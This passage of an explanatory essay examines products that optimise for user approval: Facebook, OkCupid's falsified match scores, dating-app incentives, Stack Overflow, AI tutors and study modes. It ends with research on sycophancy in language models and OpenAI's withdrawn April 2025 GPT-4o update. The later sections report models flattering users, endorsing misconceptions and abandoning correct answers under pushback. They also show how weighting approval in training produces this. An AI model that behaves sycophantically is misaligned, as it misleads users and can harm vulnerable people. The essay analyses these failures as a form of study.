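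The researchers combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into one index. Leaving Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average psychological intervention, such as therapy or mindfulness training, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook did about 22% as much. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The gain was larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

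People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the time they saved on other apps rather than with friends and family. Tracking data from some of the phones showed that people who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps. The effect might have been larger, or different in kind, if people had put their phones away.

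The sample was also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and everyone in it had been willing to leave for $25 a week, so the sample excluded people who would have demanded much more.

It seems odd to want $180 to give up something that slightly worsens your mood. One explanation is that Facebook is useful in ways that questions about mood don't capture, such as sharing news of a cousin's wedding. Another is that people overestimate how much they will miss it, which fits the fall in value after a month away, although the fall was small. A third is that somebody who leaves alone misses the invitations her friends still send through Facebook. She might be happy to leave if they all left together, but neither experiment tested that.

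Judged by their behaviour, Facebook's users got something they wanted. But they didn't get the friends' posts they asked for in surveys, and people who joined in 2010 didn't get what they had signed up for. Someone who opens Facebook today presumably expects strangers' videos. This complicates Drucker's advice to start from what customers think they are buying, because a company that gradually changes its product will also change what its customers expect.

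### OkCupid's false match scores

Dating apps make a more definite promise. The company behind Tinder says its primary purpose is to "help people make meaningful connections" and to encourage them to meet in person, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026). OkCupid, another dating service, asked users questions such as whether they believed in God or liked horror movies, and used the answers to show any two people a number for how well they matched. Christian Rudder, one of its founders, agreed in WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match* that people trusted the site to give them good matches.

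The company could not see whether two people fell in love, so it measured messages, and counted an exchange of four as a real conversation. Good matches had more conversations. But perhaps they only did so because OkCupid had told them that they were a good match. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, explained how the company tried to find out. It took pairs whose real score was 30% and told some of them that it was 90%. It also told some 90% pairs that they were only a 30% match. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) gives the share of first messages that led to a conversation:

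| | OkCupid showed 30% | OkCupid showed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Real score of 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Real score of 90% | 16% | 20% |

Bad matches that OkCupid falsely labelled 90% compatible did about as well as good matches that it gave a low score. Users also sent more first messages to people whom OkCupid had falsely recommended. Real compatibility still mattered, since good matches did better than bad ones whichever score users saw.

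These percentages are less reliable than they look. Rudder told WNYC that about 500 people had sent messages in the experiment. If 500 first messages were spread evenly over the four groups in the table, a gap as large as the one between 10% and 17% would arise by chance about one time in ten. The groups were probably even smaller, because Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* describes a version of the experiment that also included pairs with a 60% score.

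Exchanging four messages is also weak evidence of a good match. One reader replied to Rudder's post that she had spent two hours at a time with dates who bored her, hoping things would improve because the site had scored them above 90%. OkCupid would have counted her messages to them as successes. A company that cared only about conversations would show every pair of users a 90% match score, at least until users stopped believing the scores.

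OkCupid deserves some credit for testing a score it worried was worthless, and for telling the users their correct scores afterwards. Rudder argued that testing the score upheld users' trust. Another reader answered that the company's other experiments were ordinary *A/B tests*, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results, but that this one was "just lying to people". An interviewer at WNYC suggested asking for volunteers and explaining the details later. Rudder objected that people behave differently when they know somebody is studying them. Still, users expected an honest score, and some of them didn't get one. Those users had more conversations as a result, so the conversation rate could not reveal the problem.

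### Choosing by photograph

An earlier OkCupid experiment suggests that people choose dates by things that matter little once they meet. In January 2013 the company promoted a new blind-date app by removing every photo from its site for seven hours. Activity fell sharply. When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without photos, and Rudder wrote that those conversations "melted away".

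People who went on dates through the app, however, had a good time almost regardless of how attractive their partner was. On the main site they judged people by their looks as much as everybody else did, though they may still have been unusually open-minded. The app closed within six months. A company that follows what users click on will put photographs first, and users will reward it, even if photographs are a poor guide to who would be good company. But looks may matter more in a long relationship than on a single date.

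### When a successful match costs two customers

Facebook would like its satisfied users to stay, whereas a dating app loses two subscribers when it succeeds in making them a couple. Hinge, which belongs to Tinder's owner, Match Group, uses this as a selling point with the slogan "designed to be deleted".

Suppose a dating app subscription costs $20 a month. An app that finds the average user a partner in three months earns $60 per user, while a worse one that takes nine months earns $180, three times as much.

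The usual reply is that happy couples tell their friends. In the example, the faster app earns as much as the slower one if each user who leaves brings in two-thirds of a new user on average, or four new users for every three couples. The newcomers recommend the app too, so each original user leads to three users in total (1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + ... = 3). The faster app would need more referrals if the slower app's couples also recommended it, and far fewer if frustrated users gave up on the slower app. If they left after four months, the slower app would earn only $80 from each, and the faster app could match that with a quarter of a new user per departure.

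So the economics don't settle whether a dating company gains by holding back good matches. That depends on how much users talk about their success and how soon they quit if they don't find a partner, and Match Group knows far more about both than anyone outside it. Users know whether they have found a partner, but they can't tell whether a better app would have found them one sooner. Someone who has been single for six months may blame the app, her photographs or the town she lives in. This makes the quality of matching partly a credence good, which weakens the competitive pressure on slow apps.

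### The cases against Match Group

On Valentine's Day 2024, a group of users sued Match Group in a federal court in California. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company deliberately made its apps addictive to keep people paying, and that Hinge's slogan is therefore false. According to Michigan Public (2024), it blames "addictive, game-like design features" for locking users into a cycle of paying to play. Top Class Actions reports that Match Group called the claims "preposterous" because countless people had begun relationships through its apps and then deleted the apps. Those relationships would show that the apps can work, but not that they work as fast as they could.

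The court never decided who was right, because the terms of service required users to take disputes to private arbitration and a judge enforced that requirement in 2024. The case had ended by December 2025, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025). Other users will probably face the same obstacle, since Morrison and Smithurst (2025), in *Swiping Right to Arbitration*, found that nearly all the major dating apps require individual arbitration and bar class actions. The best evidence about Facebook came from a public trial in which Meta had to produce its internal experiments, and users of dating apps have little chance of forcing a similar disclosure.

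Other cases have dealt with how Match Group sells its services. The company agreed to pay $14 million to settle an FTC suit over Match.com's six-month guarantee and its handling of cancellations and disputed charges (Levine, 2026, *Match Group $14M FTC Settlement (Match.com)*). A newer proposed class action, covered in Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says*, claims that Match.com attracts subscribers by advertising their "most compatible" matches without first telling them that these cost extra. If that is true, subscribers thought the price they had paid already included the matches they signed up for.

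Greig (2026) reports in *Congressional probe faults Match Group* that nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors matched with legitimate users of Tinder and Hinge in the first nine months of 2025. According to the congressional investigators, Match Group knew that Tinder showed scammers' profiles more readily than those of ordinary users. Scammers have good reason to make their profiles attractive and answer messages promptly, so a system that promotes profiles that get responses could easily favour them. Users neither wanted nor expected to meet scammers, but until the fraud came to light, they could think such a match was a success, and the app could record it as one.

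## What happens when a product puts its mission before what users ask for?

Facebook followed its users' behaviour until friends' posts became a minor part of the feed. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, did roughly the opposite. Its rules protected the founders' aim even when they annoyed people asking questions, and by the summer of 2026 hardly anyone still posted questions there. Makers of teaching products face a similar choice, because students often want homework answers, while a tutor is supposed to make them think.

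### Stack Overflow's library

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched Stack Overflow in 2008. At the time, Google often sent programmers with technical questions to the site Experts Exchange. Atwood recalls in UXmatters' *An Interview with Jeff Atwood* (2012) that Spolsky's idea was to do what Experts Exchange did "without all the unpleasantness".

Stack Overflow's founders wanted to build a lasting library, with one good question for each programming problem and the best answers underneath. They expected most readers to be people who arrived later with the same problem. In a 2018 tweet in the *Codinghorror Twitter Archive*, Jeff Atwood, one of the founders, called a Google search result the "primary, and dominant method" by which people should use the site. But many visitors wanted somebody to help them with their own problem.

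The site relied on its users to maintain its library of questions. Experienced users can close a question that repeats an older one, which stops new answers and sends the asker to the existing page. Users can also vote a question down to warn readers that it isn't worth their time.

Suppose a beginner asks why her Python program skips items when she deletes entries from a list while looping through it. If 50 people a year post the same question and the site leaves every copy open, volunteers have to write 50 answers, and the 5,000 people who search for the problem may land on a poor one. Closing the copies gives all 5,000 a single good page. But the beginner gets a public notice that she shouldn't have asked and a link to an explanation of somebody else's code, which she may not know how to apply to her own.

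So the rules did serve users, but mostly those who never posted. Stack Overflow had two kinds of customer in Drucker's sense, and it favoured readers over askers even though it depended on askers for new material. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received an unexplained negative score. For people who wanted gentler treatment, Atwood suggested "a different place, with different rules", where nobody could vote questions down and a live human would mentor beginners.

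### Why the questions stopped

PPC Land took its figures from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

Monthly questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014. Users asked 1,076 in June 2026 and 1,442 in July. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

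Stack Overflow was already shrinking when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and complaints about hostile moderators are much older than AI assistants. But between 2016 and 2022 the number of questions fell by only about 8% a year. At that rate, programmers would have asked just over a million questions in 2025. Even at the steeper rate of 2020 to 2022, about 15% a year, they would have asked more than 800,000. They asked 109,000, nearly nine-tenths fewer than they would have under either trend, so something else reduced the number.

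In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model sort 54,600 questions, mainly about Python, by difficulty to see which kinds had declined. Basic questions made up a third of the total before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. If the same shares held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell, from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. Basic ones fell from about 37,000 to about 220.

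Early chatbots could answer easy questions, and moderators were probably also most likely to close them, so the loss of easy questions fits both explanations. Han and colleagues argue that these questions disappeared mainly from topics on which AI models had plenty of training data. That would point to AI, since rude moderators should put off beginners in every topic. But in their estimates, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions steepened by similar amounts after ChatGPT's release, 0.13 percentage points under common tags and 0.11 under rare ones. The estimate for rare tags isn't statistically significant, perhaps only because so few questions carry them.

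The timing is better evidence, as is a comparison with Reddit, a general discussion site. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research by Burtch and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit. People go to Reddit for company and opinions as well as answers. Stack Overflow discouraged chat because it cluttered its library of answers, so what remained was mostly information a language model can supply. The founders' design may therefore have made the site easier to replace.

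Moderation and AI probably combined to drive users away from Stack Overflow. For years, people who resented having their questions closed had few better places to ask. Then ChatGPT offered them immediate answers in private. Friendlier moderation might have kept more of the site's regulars, but volunteers would still have needed more than a few seconds to reply.

In a post about its traffic, Stack Overflow had predicted that AI tools would produce "a surge of new problems" and bring more people to the site with questions.

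The library still exists, with roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and the number of new questions doesn't measure how many people read the existing ones. AI developers also trained their models on it, so programmers who ask an assistant for help are partly using the library without visiting it. In that sense the founders got what they wanted. But with so few new questions, the library will cover less and less of the software that programmers use.

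### Well-written answers with mistakes in them

ChatGPT, the assistant that first drew programmers away from Stack Overflow, was often wrong. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version, which then used GPT-3.5. They checked each answer sentence by sentence and found that 52% contained incorrect information.

The researchers then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones, producing 56 pairs of ratings. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers contained errors. They failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had misled them. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

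The programmers preferred the human answer nearly two-thirds of the time and rated human answers as more correct, and ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their choices, so these figures don't show that they like wrong answers. When more than half of ChatGPT's answers contain errors, many of the ones people prefer will contain errors too. All 12 tested some code before deciding, but they tended to miss mistakes they could find only by running a program or reading long documentation. The study therefore fits the theory of credence goods, though 12 people are too few to put much weight on the percentages.

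The 52% figure is also out of date. GPT-3.5 wrote its answer in one go and couldn't run the code to see whether it worked. Current coding models run their programs, read the error messages and fix what failed, and they often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. PPC Land reports survey figures showing that 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily. People who left Stack Overflow for ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave up accuracy for speed and politeness, but they would rarely have to make that trade now for routine programming questions.

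### Duolingo's daily habit

Duolingo, a language-learning app, has a good argument for caring about what users enjoy, because a lesson teaches nothing if nobody opens it. If a rigorous app taught ten words an hour but a learner gave up after five hours, she would learn 50 words. With a more playful app that taught only six words an hour but that she used for 30 hours, she would learn 180. The playful app would serve the mission better, even though she learns less per hour.

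The argument fails if the app keeps getting easier. At one word an hour, the learner would need 180 hours to learn the same 180 words, and the company's usage figures would look very good, as those for Sam's video app did for a while.

Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, presents engagement and learning as compatible. When Duolingo (2025) announced its third-quarter results in November, he promised to make the product "even more engaging and efficacious". According to Barchart's *The 5 most interesting analyst questions from Duolingo's Q3 earnings call*, the company limited its experiments with ways to earn more from users and put more emphasis on teaching quality and user growth.

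Investors disliked the change. The shares fell by 25% in a day, even though daily users had grown by 36% in a year and revenue by 41%, according to AllInvestView's *Duolingo Inc. Class A Common Stock Q3 2025 Earnings Recap* (2025). Growth in bookings, the amount customers commit to pay, then slowed from 33% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

Users did keep coming back. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) reports that daily users grew 23% over the year to 58.7 million and that retention reached a record 84%. Monthly users grew only 10%, to 140.6 million. These figures imply that about 42% of monthly users opened the app on a typical day, up from about 37% a year earlier.

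Better teaching doesn't deserve all the credit for this. Management also credited its marketing and a one-time "Streak Revival" campaign (a streak is the number of consecutive days someone has used the app). None of these figures measures how much Spanish anyone learned, which would take a test and a comparison with similar people who studied another way.

### Students who didn't notice they had learned less

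Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran such a comparison for mathematics with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025). In each session, students practised problems on material from earlier lessons with their notes and textbook available, then took an exam without any help.

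The researchers randomly assigned students to practice with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor, or, in the control group, without AI. GPT Base was a chat program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor used the same model but followed instructions, written with teachers' input, to give hints instead of answers.

| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
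|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the scores of students without AI. If one of those students scored 30 out of 100 on both parts, a typical GPT Base user would score about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam. A GPT Tutor user would score about 68 in practice and 30 on the exam.

GPT Base users often asked for the solution and copied it, while GPT Tutor users more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. GPT Tutor users also did better during practice, even though it withheld answers. The teachers' input may explain this, because GPT-4 could get a problem wrong without it. On the exam, however, the hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain over a textbook and notes.

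Bastani and colleagues report that the students who copied didn't notice the harm to their learning or exam performance. Knowledge at Wharton adds that even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. A student sees her exam score, but not the score she would have got if she had practised without the AI. If students rated the two programs, the ratings might well not show that one had lowered their marks.

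The experiment used a 2023 model. A current one would make fewer mistakes, which would probably raise practice scores and make copying more tempting, but it wouldn't give students any more practice at solving problems themselves.

### A tutor one click away

Bastani and colleagues assigned each student a program, but Khan Academy, a nonprofit that provides free online lessons, lets students ignore its AI tutor. The tutor, Khanmigo, withholds answers and asks guiding questions.

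*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. It randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily sessions for students who had fallen behind in maths. The other grades continued with their usual teaching, which included other maths software.

Nearly all the students with Khanmigo (96%) tried it. But a typical (median) student wrote to it on just one in three of her practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where she made a mistake. Most messages were short replies to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. According to Chalkbeat, many students sent off-topic messages or tried to persuade it to give them the correct answer.

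The students still learned more than the comparison group. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 55th and 56th. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3. The gain was about what earlier research on Khan Academy without AI would predict, so the practice probably produced most of it. This gives some support for keeping learners coming back, at least if they spend the time on real exercises. Khan's main number in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* is the 0.14, which is a fair measure of the whole programme but isn't evidence that the AI tutor works.

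The Khanmigo trial had no version that gave answers, so it cannot show whether students would have used one more. A newspaper column listed by EdWorkingPapers says students avoided Khanmigo because it wouldn't give them answers, but they may not have wanted help of any kind. In a different study, many students never logged on to a reading tutor, according to the SCALE Initiative's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, compares Khanmigo to a person who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which most don't do. In the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he calls the tutor "a non-event" for a lot of students.

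Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15% of all students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. The organisation has responded by making the tutor appear during exercises and offer help without waiting for a question. In a small experiment in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a tutor that opened by itself. Students worked more slowly and got more answers right. They also did slightly better on a quiz a week later, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether they had learned more.

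### Study modes

Companies that make general assistants have added study modes, which guide students through a problem step by step. OpenAI introduced one for ChatGPT in 2025, and Anthropic and Google have their own versions.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students. Some could use study mode to prepare for exams, and others used Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries switched off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, OpenAI found no clear difference between the groups, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

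The trial shows that study mode can be better than studying without AI. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial didn't compare it with study mode, which is the comparison that matters to a student who can use either. OpenAI reports that students used study mode to different extents during the sessions, but gives no figure for how often they choose it when they could just get the answer.

The mode is easy to avoid. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* points out that students have to find it in a menu and then decide not to cheat. They may not even need to switch it off to get answers. *TeachLM* (2025), which presents a model for education, reports that when the three companies' modes were tested by hand, ChatGPT's still appeared to give away answers with little prompting. All three modes also spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew.

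Guided study is also less comfortable. In *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), observers saw high school students think more and show more signs of stress with an AI tutor than with an AI that solved the problem for them. If effort is part of why the tutor works, a company cannot remove all the discomfort without removing some of the benefit.

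University students seem more willing to use AI tutors than the Tennessee pupils were. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) cites studies of real classes in which over 80% of students often used the tutor. Some of them still copied and pasted, and how students used the tutor predicted their academic performance better than how often they used it. A high adoption rate can therefore include many people who use a tutor just to get answers.

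### When users stay

A company that withholds what users ask for learns how loyal they are only when a good substitute appears. Stack Overflow's askers posted more than two million questions a year from 2013 to 2017 under rules that many of them resented, and they stayed until something else could answer them as well. The company could easily have taken the number of questions as approval of its mission, but it partly reflected the lack of an alternative.

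A school can protect a product's mission from this competition by choosing the product for its students. The Tennessee pupils practised on Khan Academy because it was on the timetable, but the school couldn't make them use the tutor, and they ignored it. People choose for themselves whether to use an assistant made for the general public.

Users are more likely to stay voluntarily if they share the mission and can see it working. Someone who downloads Duolingo presumably wants to learn a language, or at least likes the idea, so a lesson that makes her work fits what she came for. She can also see her progress when she understands a menu in Madrid. The same person may also be a student with an essay due at midnight who wants to finish it, so a study mode that she can switch off at any moment does little to protect her. She might accept a lock that she sets in the afternoon, when she still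 intends to learn, and can't undo until the next morning. Forcing a lock on her is harder to justify, particularly if she is an adult.

Offering both products avoids some of the conflict. Atwood suggested a different place with different rules, but Stack Overflow's users found that place at another company. OpenAI runs both itself, so a student who gives up on study mode can stay with ChatGPT. However, this means the mission is applied only to students who choose it. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI said it planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models. If ChatGPT then always guided students through problems instead of giving answers, those in a hurry could get the answers from a rival's assistant.

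## How does training on user approval change an assistant?

A student who switches off study mode changes only her own conversation, but if she clicks the thumbs-up under an answer she copied, she may help train the version everyone else gets. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on this kind of feedback. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users.

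### Mixing accuracy with approval

OpenAI adds several reward signals, including correctness, safety and user approval, into a single score. A high value on one signal can therefore offset a low value on another.

Take just correctness and approval, and Dana's plan to skip three months of card payments. A blunt, correct answer warns her about fees and interest, and scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for approval. An agreeable, wrong answer tells her the plan is fine, and scores 0.2 and 0.9. If approval has weight *a* and correctness has the rest, the totals are

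blunt answer: 1.0 × (1 − *a*) + 0.4 × *a* = 1 − 0.6*a*

agreeable answer: 0.2 × (1 − *a*) + 0.9 × *a* = 0.2 + 0.7*a*

The wrong answer wins once *a* passes 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.62, which is a heavy weight on approval. The soothing answer in the earlier example was only somewhat less correct than its rival, so it won once *a* passed just 0.375. As approval gains weight, mild flattery starts to win well before outright falsehood does, and it is harder to spot.

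A developer can make training favor a wrong answer over a correct one without deciding to care less about correctness. Suppose correctness and approval count equally, and the blunt, correct answer scores 0.70 while the wrong answer scores 0.55. The developer then adds thumbs-up clicks as a third signal with the same weight. Because clicks also measure approval, approval now makes up two-thirds of the total, and the wrong answer scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.60.

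How much this matters depends on how hard the developer trains. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In the idealised version, training changes the chance of each answer like this:

new chance ∝ old chance × e^(*β* × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose the model initially gives Dana the agreeable wrong answer 20% of the time, and *β* is 20. With equal weights, training cuts that to about 1%. With two-thirds of the weight on approval, training raises it to about 49%. Strong training turns a small difference in the weights into a large difference in behaviour. If the model never gave the wrong answer before training, it wouldn't start giving it under either weighting.

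### The update that testers liked

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Its account does not say how much weight each signal had, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shift was.

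A thumbs-down is informative because it usually means something went wrong. The meaning of a thumbs-up is less clear. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wondered who regularly clicks it. Most people presumably click neither, and those who do usually click soon after reading the answer. Dana, for example, would rate the answer weeks before the first late fee arrived.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports on OpenAI's testing of a new version of its model that staff called HH. The version generally looked good in offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who also liked it. HH stood out from a handful of candidates because users preferred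 its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' unease, and it launched the model because users had responded well. A week later, it said this was "the wrong call".

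The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team never formally objected. But if the Times is right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch.

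OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test results were favorable, but within days the public reaction was negative. One likely reason is that the test recorded each person's reactions separately, while people online could compare their experiences. Being called a genius is less pleasant once you learn that ChatGPT says it to everybody. The people who complained were the most vocal users and may have been a minority. OpenAI acted on their complaints despite its own favorable ratings, which was easier because its Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

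OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was also better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. Because users get all of a model's traits together, their continued use of GG couldn't show whether they wanted the flattery or the coding ability.

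A/B tests and user ratings could easily miss the people at greatest risk. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress. When it later analysed a sample, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them ill. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 participants would include about seven such people, and they might well give an agreeable model excellent ratings.

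OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give hands-on testers more weight, explain even small updates, and sometimes run an early "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback. Alpha volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, so this phase would add feedback without making it more representative.

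Many well-informed people thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. Lambert disagreed and blamed errors in training and measurement. He reported that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies do not have user retention "remotely on their radar". That may be true of the trainers, but the candidate HH was chosen partly because people came back to it, so the selection process favoured retention even if the trainers did not intend it.

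### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers differed on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer they chose. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The workers also rewarded truthfulness.

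Companies cannot ask people about every answer, so they train a *preference model* to predict which answer people would choose. Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test Anthropic's preference model for its assistant Claude 2. The model rated a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually rated the correction higher, although on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false answer higher 45% of the time. The lack of explanation in the bare corrections therefore accounted for much of the apparent preference for agreement. The test was also severe, because the researchers had picked each false answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

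Most early work did not separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did so for three datasets of human choices. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

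| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | False or refuted moral and interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the part of users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

People's overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The exception is the 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback rewards sycophancy more when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because that person may believe a mistake in the question. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, made the same suggestion. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to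 prove it. If it is right, thumbs-up clicks are a particularly risky signal, since the person clicking is nearly always the person who asked.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took many questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Training on approval can therefore make an assistant more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority, and an average score may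 not show the second effect.

### Sycophancy before anyone has rated anything

Some of the newest research casts doubt on approval as the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After learning only to imitate example answers, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the test of opinions, one model, OLMo 3, had its biggest increase in a later, final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. It sided with users 82% of the time before that stage and 94% after it.

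In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that the term "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. Every model they tested shifted towards an answer suggested in the question ("I think the answer is B") before it was trained as an assistant. At that stage, the models even shifted more towards answers attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent before assistant training but present in every model afterwards.

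These results show that users' vanity is not the only source of the problem, but training on approval may still have contributed to it in GPT‑4o. The models in both studies are small, and none of their developers had clicks from ChatGPT's users to train on. OpenAI changed an existing model within weeks, and people noticed the difference within a day. Approval may also affect a model earlier than the training stages suggest, because the example answers sometimes come from older models that developers had already trained on approval.

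Yang and colleagues attribute more of the responsibility to developers, who choose the training data, than to users' preferences. That seems right for GPT‑4o too, because OpenAI decided how to use the clicks users gave to answers they liked.

### Warmth has a price

Training a model to be friendlier can make it less accurate, even without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), had GPT‑4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models, including GPT‑4o, to imitate the warmer answers, then tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

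The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average in the results.) The increase was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points, and it depended on what else the user had written:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
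|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
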